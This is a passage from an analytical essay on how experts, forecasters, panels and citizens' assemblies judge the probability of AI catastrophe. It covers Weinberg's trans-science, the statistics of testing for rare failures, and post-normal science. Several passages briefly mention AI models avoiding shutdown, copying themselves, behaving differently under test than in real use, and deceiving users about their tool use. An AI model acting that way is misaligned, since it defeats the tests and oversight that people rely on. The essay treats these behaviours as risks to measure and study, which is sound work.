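Many of those who changed their estimates said the project's arguments were not the reason. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, as each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But the summaries may have missed something. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's post noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's opening claim, that survival requires many things to go right. Lifland found the same framing missing from Carlsmith's report.

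Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A "yes" would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory, and a "no" would reassure the others. But one of the top cruxes would be expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects were not strong cruxes, though people often argue about them.

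The groups agreed about much of the technology. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance, and the median worried participant 88, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive domains. They differed on four later questions:

- how long it will take AI to go far beyond human abilities in every relevant domain;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
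- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the dangers.

The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Their estimates were closer for the chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being: 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the sceptics. Much of the dispute about 2100 is therefore about how soon AI will have these effects.

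The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report also accepted most of his claims about the technology but rejected those about what would follow. In both cases, asking more machine learning researchers when powerful AI will arrive would do little to settle the disagreement. It would help more to study how institutions respond to accidents, or what a hostile AI could do against people trying to stop it.

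More generally, the institute found that sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. An integrator would have to decide which starting point is better, and no specialist in the table could settle that.

Such exchanges can still be useful. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried the method, about 34 percent said that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said that they had not, and 41 percent said that it was complicated. The institute also studied only a small group, and it deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly. Still, its study suggests that teaching specialists each other's arguments is not enough to produce a shared estimate.

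### How two international panels combine fields

The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, drew on more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It divides the subject into what AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them, so specialists can work on the parts they know. It describes the evidence and the disagreement among experts about whether people will lose control of AI, but does not give an overall probability of catastrophe.

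The United Nations set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The General Assembly asked for a range of disciplines and a balance of regions and sexes, so the panel is broader by design than a group of AI researchers. Members serve in a personal capacity. Their main task is to summarize existing research each year in a way that is relevant to policy but doesn't recommend any. The panel covers AI's benefits as well as its risks and isn't required to estimate an overall probability.

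Leaving out that number is understandable. A panel that multiplied its members' estimates would have to choose between premises and conclusions, decide whose opinion counts on which question, and defend a result that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But governments still have to decide how much to spend on prevention, and any decision implies some view of how large the risk is. If the experts don't combine the parts, officials who know less about each part will have to. A panel could help them without publishing an overall figure by stating which premises its members disagree about most, and how much the overall risk would change if each side were right.

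## Questions that science can state but cannot answer

A panel could include the best specialist in every relevant field and still not know how likely an AI catastrophe is. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, met the same difficulty in disputes about nuclear power. In 1972 Weinberg, in *Science and Trans-Science*, gave the name *trans-scientific* to questions of fact that people can state in the language of science but that science cannot answer. His examples suggest four reasons why a question might be trans-scientific:

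- The experiment would have to be impracticably large.
- The event is too rare to observe.
- The subject varies too much, as individual people do.
- The issue is what is valuable, not what is true.

Weinberg himself counted three, because he treated rare events as another case where an answer would cost too much.

### Mice, reactors and what scientists owe the public

Weinberg's example of an experiment that could not be done in practice concerned low doses of radiation. Thirty roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit that regulators then accepted for the public, would raise the rate by half a percent. Weinberg wrote that confirming this directly would take about 8 billion mice at 95 percent confidence, or 195 million at 60 percent.

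Experimenters can use fewer mice if they raise the dose. Thirty times the dose should have thirty times the effect, and the number of mice needed falls with the square of the effect, to about 10 million. But they must then extrapolate back to the low dose. Weinberg mentioned indirect evidence that the effect of X-rays grows with the square of the dose. If so, 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate by only 0.0025 percent, 1/200 of the increase expected if the effect were proportional to the dose.

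Engineers estimate the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident by listing the sequences of component failures that could cause one and calculating from the known failure rates. The result might be one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted such figures because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor could fail. Checking the figure directly would mean running about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Even that might not be enough, because there would be a 37 percent chance of seeing no accident if the figure were right.

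Weinberg thought social scientists could at best predict the average behaviour of large groups. But during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy needed to know what one man, Nikita Khrushchev, would do. Weinberg's questions of value included how to choose between pure and applied research.

Weinberg thought scientists' most important duty to the public was to say clearly where science ends. Reactor experts knew that if every safety rod in a boiling-water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, a catastrophe would follow unless something else prevented it. But they did not know whether all the rods could fail at once. In a bitter dispute about low-level radiation, neither side was quite willing to say that nobody could resolve the question.

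Weinberg still wanted scientists to take part in such debates, because they know the facts closest to the unanswerable question and can keep the argument disciplined. He favoured hearings in which opponents cross-examine each other, since these push experts to admit what they don't know. He left questions of value to politics.

### Which parts of an AI catastrophe science can't settle

Weinberg's reasons apply to some parts of the question about AI catastrophe and not to others.

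| Question | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| How often does a finished model take a certain harmful action? | None if it is common; the number of tests if it is rare |
| Will all the safeguards around a model fail together? | Rarity, and ways of failing that nobody has thought of |
| Will a particular company's leaders delay a profitable release? | The variability of individual people |
| Could people regain control from AI far more capable than they are? | No safe experiment |
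| What chance of catastrophe would the benefits justify? | A question of value |

The question about regaining control most resembles what Weinberg wrote about engineering. A company can build a jet engine and test it at full size, but nobody builds a trial version of the Aswan Dam. An AI model is like the jet engine because its developer has the finished product before release. A contest between a hostile AI and the whole of society is more like the dam, because a full-scale trial would be the catastrophe.

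Like the engineers' lists of failures, Carlsmith's six premises may leave something out. Even so, research on one answerable premise could show that the route to catastrophe they describe is very unlikely, though no single finding could show that it's likely. The probability that all six premises are true can't be higher than the probability of any one of them. If researchers showed that one premise had at most a 0.1 percent chance of being true, the route would have at most a 0.1 percent chance too, whatever the answers to the trans-scientific parts.

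### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 percent. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so *np* must equal −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. The bound is therefore

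upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, traces bounds of this kind to 1934. By this rule, 300 trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above 1 percent, and three million rule out a rate above one in a million. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, so testers would need about 4.7 million trials to rule out the same one-in-a-million rate.

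Ruling out a rate with 95 percent confidence means that a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing, not that there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate is lower. What someone should believe after the test also depends on what they believed before it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts with one that does so once in 2,000. Someone who thought the two equally likely and then saw 520 clean results should lower the probability of the worse model only from 50 to about 44 percent.

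Running 3 million trials on software is far more practical than running 8 billion on mice. If each trial takes a minute, a thousand copies of a model could finish in 50 hours. But if each trial is a long task that costs $100, the total is $300 million.

A failure rate of one in a million may also be much too high. To be 95 percent confident that a system will average less than one failure in a given number of uses, testers need three times that number of trials without a failure. If people gave a system a billion tasks a day, showing that it would average less than one failure a year would take more than a trillion trials. The largest of the eight sets of safety tests that Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts. Kaur concludes that such sets are adequate for harms that occur about 1 percent of the time but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

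### Why tests are not a sample of real use

The rule of three assumes that each trial is drawn independently from the conditions in which the system will be used. AI tests violate this assumption in several ways, most of which make a test with no failures less reassuring.

Testers often write many prompts from a few templates, so a model that passes one is likely to pass its near-copies. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57 percent to roughly 2 percent.

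Test prompts also differ from what users ask. Kaur compared two well-known sets of test prompts with 9,089 real queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so the test prompts may be closer to what attackers write. But without an assumption linking the tests to real use, a clean result puts no upper limit on how often a system will fail there. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

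Attackers don't choose prompts at random either. Someone who finds the one prompt in a million that defeats a safeguard can use it every day and share it with others. Because copies of a model are identical, whatever makes one copy fail may make thousands fail at once. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

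Statisticians have a partial answer to Weinberg's worry about failures that nobody has thought of. In 1953 I. J. Good published a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind from the number of kinds seen exactly once. If testers run 10,000 sessions and 20 kinds of failure each appear once, the chance that the next session will contain a new kind is about 20 in 10,000, or 0.2 percent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often developers check it, so they can stop testing as soon as the bound is low enough without biasing the result.

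In its basic form, this method also requires test cases drawn independently from real use, though Li and colleagues extend it to cases where testers know how the tests differ from real use. It puts an upper bound on how often new kinds of failure will occur, but not on how bad they will be. A 0.01 percent chance per session of a new kind of failure is tolerable if the worst result is a garbled file, but not if it is a regional blackout.

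### Who draws the line

Weinberg's advice to say where science ends assumes that scientists can do so impartially. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the role of science in law and politics, doubts this. Whoever draws the line between science and policy influences who gets to decide, and in a paper on the regulation of cancer-causing chemicals, Jasanoff argues that scientists, officials and interest groups all draw it in ways that serve their own interests, and that "trans-science" is one of the terms they fight over.

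This could happen with AI. A company that calls the danger from its next model unknowable can dismiss its critics' warnings as opinion. If it calls the question scientific instead, it can ask legislators to wait for more results. Campaigners can use the same labels to demand a public vote, or a ban until the tests are complete.

In *Judgment Under Siege*, Jasanoff adds that the normal state of knowledge in many areas that matter to policy is incoherence rather than consensus. If so, Weinberg's procedure, in which science first settles everything it can and leaves the rest to others, will rarely work as neatly as he hoped.

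This is a good reason to ask who benefits when someone calls a question unanswerable. It doesn't make the line between answerable and unanswerable questions arbitrary, since ruling out a rate above one in a million takes three million clean trials whether a company or one of its critics does the calculation. The choice of one in a million as the rate to rule out is much more open to Jasanoff's objection.

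### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that ordinary science also requires value judgments. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of such a mistake *inductive risk*.

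Kaur's formulas show how much these values can matter. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to do harm in 1 percent of trials or in half a percent. If releasing the worse model would be 10 times as bad as needlessly delaying the better one, the regulator should ask for 458 trials without harm. If it would be 100 times as bad, the regulator should ask for 915, or about 92,000 if both harm rates were a hundred times lower. Two regulators who agreed on every fact could therefore disagree about whether a company had tested its model enough.

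In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and let other people decide what risks to take. Forecasters do roughly this. Rudner had expected this reply and thought that settling on a probability also means deciding that the evidence for it is good enough.

Heather Douglas later argued that values influence research even before anyone calculates a probability. In studies of the chemical dioxin, pathologists disagreed about which rats had liver tumours, and someone had to decide how to classify the doubtful cases. AI testers make similar choices, and those who count borderline answers as harmful will report a higher rate of harm than those who don't.

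Rudner and Douglas are right that values can't be confined to a separate class of questions, contrary to what Weinberg's scheme suggests. Still, the role of values is limited. A regulator's values can properly affect how many clean trials it demands, but its hope that a model is safe is no reason to ignore a failure. Testers can also publish their thresholds and doubtful cases, so that people with other values can redo the calculation.

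### A question that became testable

Better methods also let science answer some questions that it previously could not. In a letter about Weinberg's paper *Science and Trans-Science*, the physicist Harvey Brooks asked for a distinction between questions that science inherently cannot answer and questions that it cannot answer yet.

Developers can now measure how often AI assistants deceive their users, and can estimate it before releasing a model. Only a few years ago, this was a matter of speculation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes forecasts of how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehavior, including deceiving users about its use of tools. The researchers tested the model in simulated conversations and adjusted the results using the records of earlier models. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of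 the rates they found after release.

That accuracy is enough to tell a problem that affects 1 percent of conversations from one that affects 0.01 percent, but it is little help in forecasting an event that might happen once in history. An AI model did the grading, so any deception it failed to notice would be missing from both the forecast and the later count.

Science may also be unable to answer other questions about AI, such as whether people would keep control of more capable systems. Researchers could learn a lot about this by studying how well weaker models supervise stronger ones, but they would have to extrapolate to conditions they could not test, as did the scientists who gave mice large doses of radiation. Better experiments can give people a clearer idea of the risk they would be accepting, but will never settle how much risk is acceptable.

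### Whether governments may act on unexplained probabilities

Governments have to make policy before these questions are settled. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can measure skill at forecasting extinction. They also make a separate argument about legitimacy, based on the liberal principle that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A person who gives odds on a horse race owes nobody an explanation, because people can ignore the odds, but they can't ignore a law. An official who relies on a probability must therefore be able to explain it to the public, and the forecaster has to supply the explanation.

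Narayanan and Kapoor think this matters most when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall unevenly. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The companies and users who would lose these models could fairly ask why, and "the median expert said 3 percent" is a poor answer. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts in academic work or in private companies' decisions. They put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and say they would examine low estimates just as strictly if anyone used them to justify restrictions.

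Asking for an explanation is reasonable, and Lackey asks much the same of experts who advise laypeople. It is less clear how good the explanation has to be. Carlsmith explained his probabilities at length, and reasonable people still reject them. If a government could act only on estimates that no reasonable person rejects, it could do little about a new danger until the danger was obvious.

A government that refuses to estimate the risk still makes a policy choice. Suppose a safety rule would cost $20 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. On expected costs alone, the rule is worth having if the chance of disaster is above 0.4 percent (0.5 × 0.004 × $10 trillion = $20 billion). A government that rejects the rule because of expected costs is acting as though the chance were below 0.4 percent, even if it never gives a figure. The people the disaster would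 harm could also ask the government to justify leaving them exposed to a risk they never accepted.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. This is another estimate about the same uncertain future, and it needs the same kind of defence.

They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A government can justify some of these without giving any probability of catastrophe. For example, it could require a company to test a model more because the tests so far can't rule out a dangerous failure in one use out of 200. Anyone can check that reasoning, including the company paying for the tests.

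Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, developed this approach in November, when they announced a new research organisation. They consider AI a transformative technology but expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how fast it transforms society. They want to reform institutions while keeping the stability that institutions provide. They favour many kinds of defence against AI's risks and think resilience, the most neglected of these, should become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend only on how developers train models or on who has access to them.

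People can prepare for risks from AI without knowing the probability of extinction. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is safer whether the chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack is 1 percent or 30 percent. Weinberg noticed something similar with nuclear reactors. New designs emitted a hundredth or less of the radiation that the original standards allowed, which did more to calm the dispute about low doses than any experiment on mice could have.

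But backup systems help much less against an AI that can find and disable them, so a government with a limited budget still has to judge how much to spend on preventing a disaster that society might not survive.

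## Widening the circle of reviewers beyond specialists

A government deciding how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe will normally have specialists check the evidence. In *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993) argue that for some decisions, people with a stake in the outcome should check the evidence too.

The "normal" in "post-normal" comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science who called the routine puzzle-solving between scientific revolutions "normal science". Funtowicz and Ravetz call an issue post-normal when the facts are uncertain, people disagree about values, the stakes are high and decisions are urgent. One of their examples is rising sea levels. A port that waits for certainty may have too little time left to build defences or move people.

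### Two axes and three zones

Funtowicz and Ravetz draw a diagram with uncertainty on one axis and decision stakes on the other. Stakes include all the costs, benefits and values that matter to the people involved. The diagram has three zones:

| Zone | Uncertainty | Stakes | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied science | Standard routines, such as statistics, can handle it | Low and simple | Specialists and users |
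| Professional consultancy | It takes judgment about how reliable theories and data are | A client's purposes, which may be complex | Clients as well |
| Post-normal science | It borders on ignorance | Many groups with conflicting purposes | Everyone with a stake |

An issue is post-normal on the diagram if either uncertainty or stakes are high, whereas the four conditions seem to require both. Suppose astronomers know that an asteroid will hit a city next month. The stakes are very high, but the residents can't improve the orbit calculation, though they might well improve the evacuation plan. The four conditions therefore seem a better guide to when scientific evidence needs outside reviewers.

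Funtowicz and Ravetz also distinguish post-normal issues from Weinberg's trans-scientific questions, which they think differ from applied science only in scale or feasibility. Everyone can agree on what an experiment with eight billion mice would measure, but on a post-normal issue people may also disagree about what to measure.

### What the extra reviewers are for

An extended peer community may include patients, local residents, journalists and pressure groups as well as accredited scientists. Its members bring what Funtowicz and Ravetz call "extended facts", such as anecdotes, informal surveys and leaked official documents. People in one American community, for example, noticed a pattern in vague symptoms before doctors recognised Lyme disease.

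Funtowicz and Ravetz say that post-normal science complements ordinary science, and they do not propose settling facts by vote. They base their case on the quality of the evidence that goes into a decision, not on a general wish for more democracy. They compare extended peers, the reviewers from outside the specialty, to the referees of a scientific paper. A referee who finds a mistake improves the paper without deciding by vote whether its conclusion is true.

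Funtowicz and Ravetz want these reviewers to consider the process, the product, the people and the purpose. For an AI safety test, the reviewers might ask how the testers chose their prompts, whether the result applies to a real hospital, who paid the testers, and what decision the test is meant to support.

### Whether AI risk meets the four conditions

The facts about AI catastrophe look uncertain, since reviewers of Carlsmith's report put the risk anywhere from 0.00002 to 77 percent. But someone confident in an estimate at either end could deny that the uncertainty is large. Other facts about AI are fairly certain, such as how often a particular facial recognition system confuses two people.

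Values are in dispute only in part. Nearly everyone opposes human extinction, but people disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

High stakes are the easiest condition to defend, because even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. A sceptic could reply that, by this reasoning, almost any imaginable disaster has high stakes.

Urgency is more controversial. If Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year is right, there is almost no time, while someone who expects AGI after 2050 may think ordinary research can come first. Urgency is also an awkward reason for adding reviewers, because a wider review usually takes longer.

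Someone who thinks advanced AI is far off and almost certainly safe has little reason to call AI risk post-normal. Whether the label fits therefore depends partly on the forecasts that the extra reviewers would examine.

### What a bare percentage hides

Funtowicz and Ravetz also devised a notation, NUSAP, for showing how good a number is. The letters stand for *numeral*, *unit*, *spread*, *assessment* and *pedigree*. Spread is the range of plausible values, assessment is an expert judgment of reliability, and pedigree is a rating of how people produced the number.

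Van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues, in *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*, applied it to Dutch estimates of polluting vapours from paint. They scored each input from 0 to 4 on four criteria. The estimated national total was 52,000 tonnes, with a spread of only about 15 percent either way. But one important input, the share of polluting compounds in imported paint, scored 4.5 out of 16. A reader who saw only the total and its spread would not have known that the total depended on a weak assumption.

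The same notation can describe the AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk in the XPT:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 3 |
| Unit | Percent chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 |
| Spread | 0.25 to 12 percent (the middle half of the experts' estimates) |
| Assessment | Low reliability, since nobody has shown skill at forecasting such events |
| Pedigree | 3 out of 16 |

The assessment and the pedigree are judgments that other people could dispute. The pedigree score comes from applying van der Sluijs and colleagues' criteria as follows:

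| Criterion | What earns a 4 | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | An exact measure of the thing itself | 1 | The XPT measured opinions about the risk |
| Empirical basis | A large sample of direct measurements | 1 | The estimates are educated guesses |
| Method | The best available practice | 1 | Nobody knows how reliable the method is over decades |
| Validation | A comparison with independent measurements | 0 | There is nothing to compare the estimates with |

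A surgeon might also give a figure of 3 percent, for the risk of infection after an operation, because 300 of 10,000 similar patients became infected. The spread would be about 2.7 to 3.3 percent, and the pedigree would be close to the maximum. Without the rest of the notation, the surgeon's figure and the XPT's look equally reliable.

A low pedigree score is a reason not to let a decision depend on whether the risk is 2 percent or 3. The true figure could as easily be above 3 percent as below it.

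A defender of the XPT might give its method a 2, and a sceptic might give its empirical basis a 0. Van der Sluijs's team has reviewers discuss their scores without requiring them to agree, because the team treats disagreement as part of the uncertainty. It judges assumptions by other criteria, including whether stakeholders would make the same assumption and whether the analyst's interests influenced it. People with no skill at forecasting could help answer these questions, for example by asking why a survey counts extinction but not a future in which people survive under permanent surveillance.

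### An extended group of experts in the UK

The sociologist Noortje Marres and colleagues at the University of Warwick consulted something close to an extended peer community. They defined an expert as anyone with experience of the issue and a commitment to genuine debate, a definition taken from Ravetz and Funtowicz. In autumn 2021 they asked such people in the UK to name the most important AI controversies of the previous ten years, and the most frequent answer was facial recognition.

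According to Shaping AI's *Shifting AI controversies* (2023), the team then chose five disputes in which research played a large part and analysed how people argued about them on Twitter. One was about COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. In March 2023 about 35 people met in London to assess the five disputes.

*The Shape-Shifter*, by Gobbo, Marres and colleagues, describes the method. Participants included staff from Amnesty, the government's Office for AI, the drug company AstraZeneca and the Serpentine Galleries. They cut strips of cardboard to show how much an issue mattered, how local it was, how hard it was to solve, how many people held power over it and who took part in the debate. Each group then agreed on ratings and used plasticine to model the debate it would rather have. The COMPAS group chopped up a strip to show how the debate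 had excluded people.

All five groups thought that relatively few actors held power, and a common worry was the power of technology companies. Carlsmith's six premises do not include this concern, so the workshop somewhat supports the idea that a wider group will frame the problem differently. But the team had recruited participants from people who answered its consultation, so a defendant scored by COMPAS would have had little chance of being invited. Neither account of the workshop reports any change in policy.

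Marres and colleagues call AI a "super-controversy". *Artificial Intelligence as Political Antagonism* criticises their approach for still making legitimate participation depend on articulate criticism. A worker who resents a new AI system but can't explain why might have little influence in a workshop run this way.

### Citizens' assemblies

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a different method, which EPFL, a Swiss technical university, used in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents of French-speaking Switzerland, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 volunteered for the assembly. The organisers then used a weighted lottery to choose 40 people of varied ages, education and political views.

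Over four days, the participants questioned experts, met two members of parliament and agreed on 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a label for human-made work, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. In a survey afterwards, participants viewed AI more favourably on average than before. The final report, published in February 2026, mentions no change in policy.

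In the original questionnaire, 63 percent of respondents were very or extremely worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. In its opening statement, the assembly calls for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself, but none of its 20 proposals is mainly about losing control of AI. Participants may have preferred to address problems that Swiss authorities could solve. The programme may also have influenced their choices, since the introductory lecture covered AI's history, how it works, the resources it needs and Swiss projects.

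Ireland has held a smaller exercise on a narrower subject, AI in healthcare. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that a jury of 24 people met from September to December 2024 and made 25 recommendations, including strong regulation. A parliamentary committee's first interim report later called for a national citizens' assembly on AI, according to the broadcaster RTÉ. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the committee repeated the call in June 2026.

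Assemblies chosen by lottery differ somewhat from the extended peer community Funtowicz and Ravetz had in mind, which draws on people who know the problem at first hand. A lottery produces a cross-section of the public, most of whom have no special experience of the issue. Such a group is better placed to say what risks the public would accept, but less able than nurses who use an AI system every day to judge whether its developer has overlooked a danger.

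### What people who forecast badly can add

In the XPT, educated members of the public forecast far less accurately than experts or superforecasters. This would be a good reason to exclude them if their job were to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Advocates of including them as extended peers reply that their job should instead be to examine how specialists have framed the question, which harms specialists have left out, and whether specialists' assumptions hold in practice.

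In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) discuss a case that supports this reply. British scientific advisers concluded that the weedkiller 2,4,5-T was safe if farm workers took suitable precautions. The workers did not dispute the toxicology, but they knew that nobody could take those precautions in everyday conditions, and they told the advisers so.

Forecasts about AI often depend on assumptions about how people do their jobs. For example, an estimate of the risk from AI agents in banks might assume that a person checks every large payment. The clerks who do the checking know whether they read each request or approve 200 an hour without reading them, so they can correct the forecast even if they don't know how to make one.

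It is harder to find people with this kind of knowledge about catastrophe. *A tale of two controversies* (Poletti, Marres and colleagues, 2026), which draws on consultations with experts in the UK, France, Germany and Canada, distinguishes disputes over particular uses of AI, which tend to involve organised groups with demonstrable stakes, from the more diffuse controversy over generative AI, which concerns the general public. Extinction is an extreme case of a diffuse concern, since it would affect everyone and nobody has experience of the superintelligent systems that might cause it. Bank clerks and nurses can still help assess some of the steps that might lead to a catastrophe.

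### Where to stop

Collins and Evans think social scientists have shown that accredited specialists shouldn't make technical decisions alone, but have not said how far participation should extend, a question they call the Problem of Extension. They aim the objection at science studies in general, but it applies to Funtowicz and Ravetz, who include everyone with a stake in the issue, which would be about eight billion people if AI could kill everyone.

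Collins and Evans would widen the circle only to people with relevant specialist experience, whether or not they have formal qualifications. This includes the farm workers but excludes many scientists. A celebrated physicist who has never worked on AI would have no more say than any other citizen.

Few people demand a public role in setting interest rates. Elected politicians can give a central bank a target and leave economists to meet it. Similarly, the public could decide what risk from AI is acceptable, and specialists could judge whether a system meets that standard. However, a central bank soon learns whether inflation is on target, while AI specialists may never learn whether their estimate of a rare catastrophe was right. The public therefore has more reason to examine how specialists reach their judgments about AI.

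Funtowicz and Ravetz don't say when to stop adding reviewers, but their aim suggests stopping when new reviewers no longer find anything new. I. J. Good's method for estimating the chance of a new kind of observation could help organisers judge when that point is near. If reviewers make 200 comments and 10 of the problems they mention come up only once, there is about a 5 percent chance that the next comment will raise a new problem. This estimate works only if the next reviewers resemble the earlier ones, so organisers would have to try several kinds of people before stopping.

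### Weak evidence and organised interests

Another worry is that people will call an issue post-normal to excuse poor evidence. Funtowicz and Ravetz give some reason for this worry by suggesting that complementary medicine could be a typical case of post-normal science. Patients can say whether a treatment suits their lives, but without a controlled trial they can't tell whether it works. In AI, a campaigner could use the label to defend an alarming anecdote, or a company to defend reassuring ones from satisfied customers. Reviewers should be free to submit either kind, but anecdotes should get a low pedigree score whoever supplies them.

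Wider review can also let in organised interests. Funtowicz and Ravetz admit that some participants will make special-interest demands or refuse to listen to contrary evidence, and they leave open whether such people belong in an extended peer community. An open invitation also favours those who can pay staff to attend, which in AI means mainly the large companies.

Selecting participants by lottery gives companies less chance to fill the seats, but organisers still choose the speakers and questions. In one proposal, the Swiss assembly called for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example. EPFL's AI Center organised the assembly and helped pay for it, and one of its professors gave the introductory lecture. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. They may well have reached the proposal independently, but the rating can't show whether they did.

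### How to tell whether wider review helps

So far, organisers have mostly measured whether participants were satisfied and whether their opinions changed, not whether anyone's judgment improved. In an early case mentioned by Collins and Evans, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a panel of 12 residents in 1976 whether to allow research on recombinant DNA. The panel said yes, under conditions much like the national guidelines, and those who took part widely considered the process a success. It may have made the decision more legitimate, but the panel's agreement with the guidelines doesn't by itself show that the residents improved them.

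Nesta, a British innovation charity, ran a more careful experiment, with 36 workshops on AI in public services for 280 people. Everyone watched the same nine short videos, and in half the sessions, chosen at random, participants also questioned an independent AI expert. The questioning made almost no difference to their conclusions. The videos may already have told them enough, but the result is discouraging for anyone who expects outsiders to improve evidence by questioning experts.

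A better test would count reviewers' mistakes. Researchers could collect risk assessments for AI systems that hospitals are about to introduce and assign each assessment at random to a group of reviewers. Some groups would contain only specialists, while others of the same size would include nurses and patients. After a year, researchers would compare the harms each group predicted with those that occurred. They would also have to count false alarms, since a group could predict every harm by listing everything imaginable.

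Suppose specialists alone would predict 40 percent of the harms and mixed groups 55 percent. The researchers would need about 170 harms in each arm of the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and more if several harms came from the same hospital.

A good result would show that nurses and patients improve judgments about AI in hospitals, but not that they improve estimates of extinction risk. To test that, researchers could give specialists anonymous comments on an estimate from both outsiders and other specialists, and record which comments led them to correct an error. This test is weaker because specialists might reject a good comment or accept a bad one.
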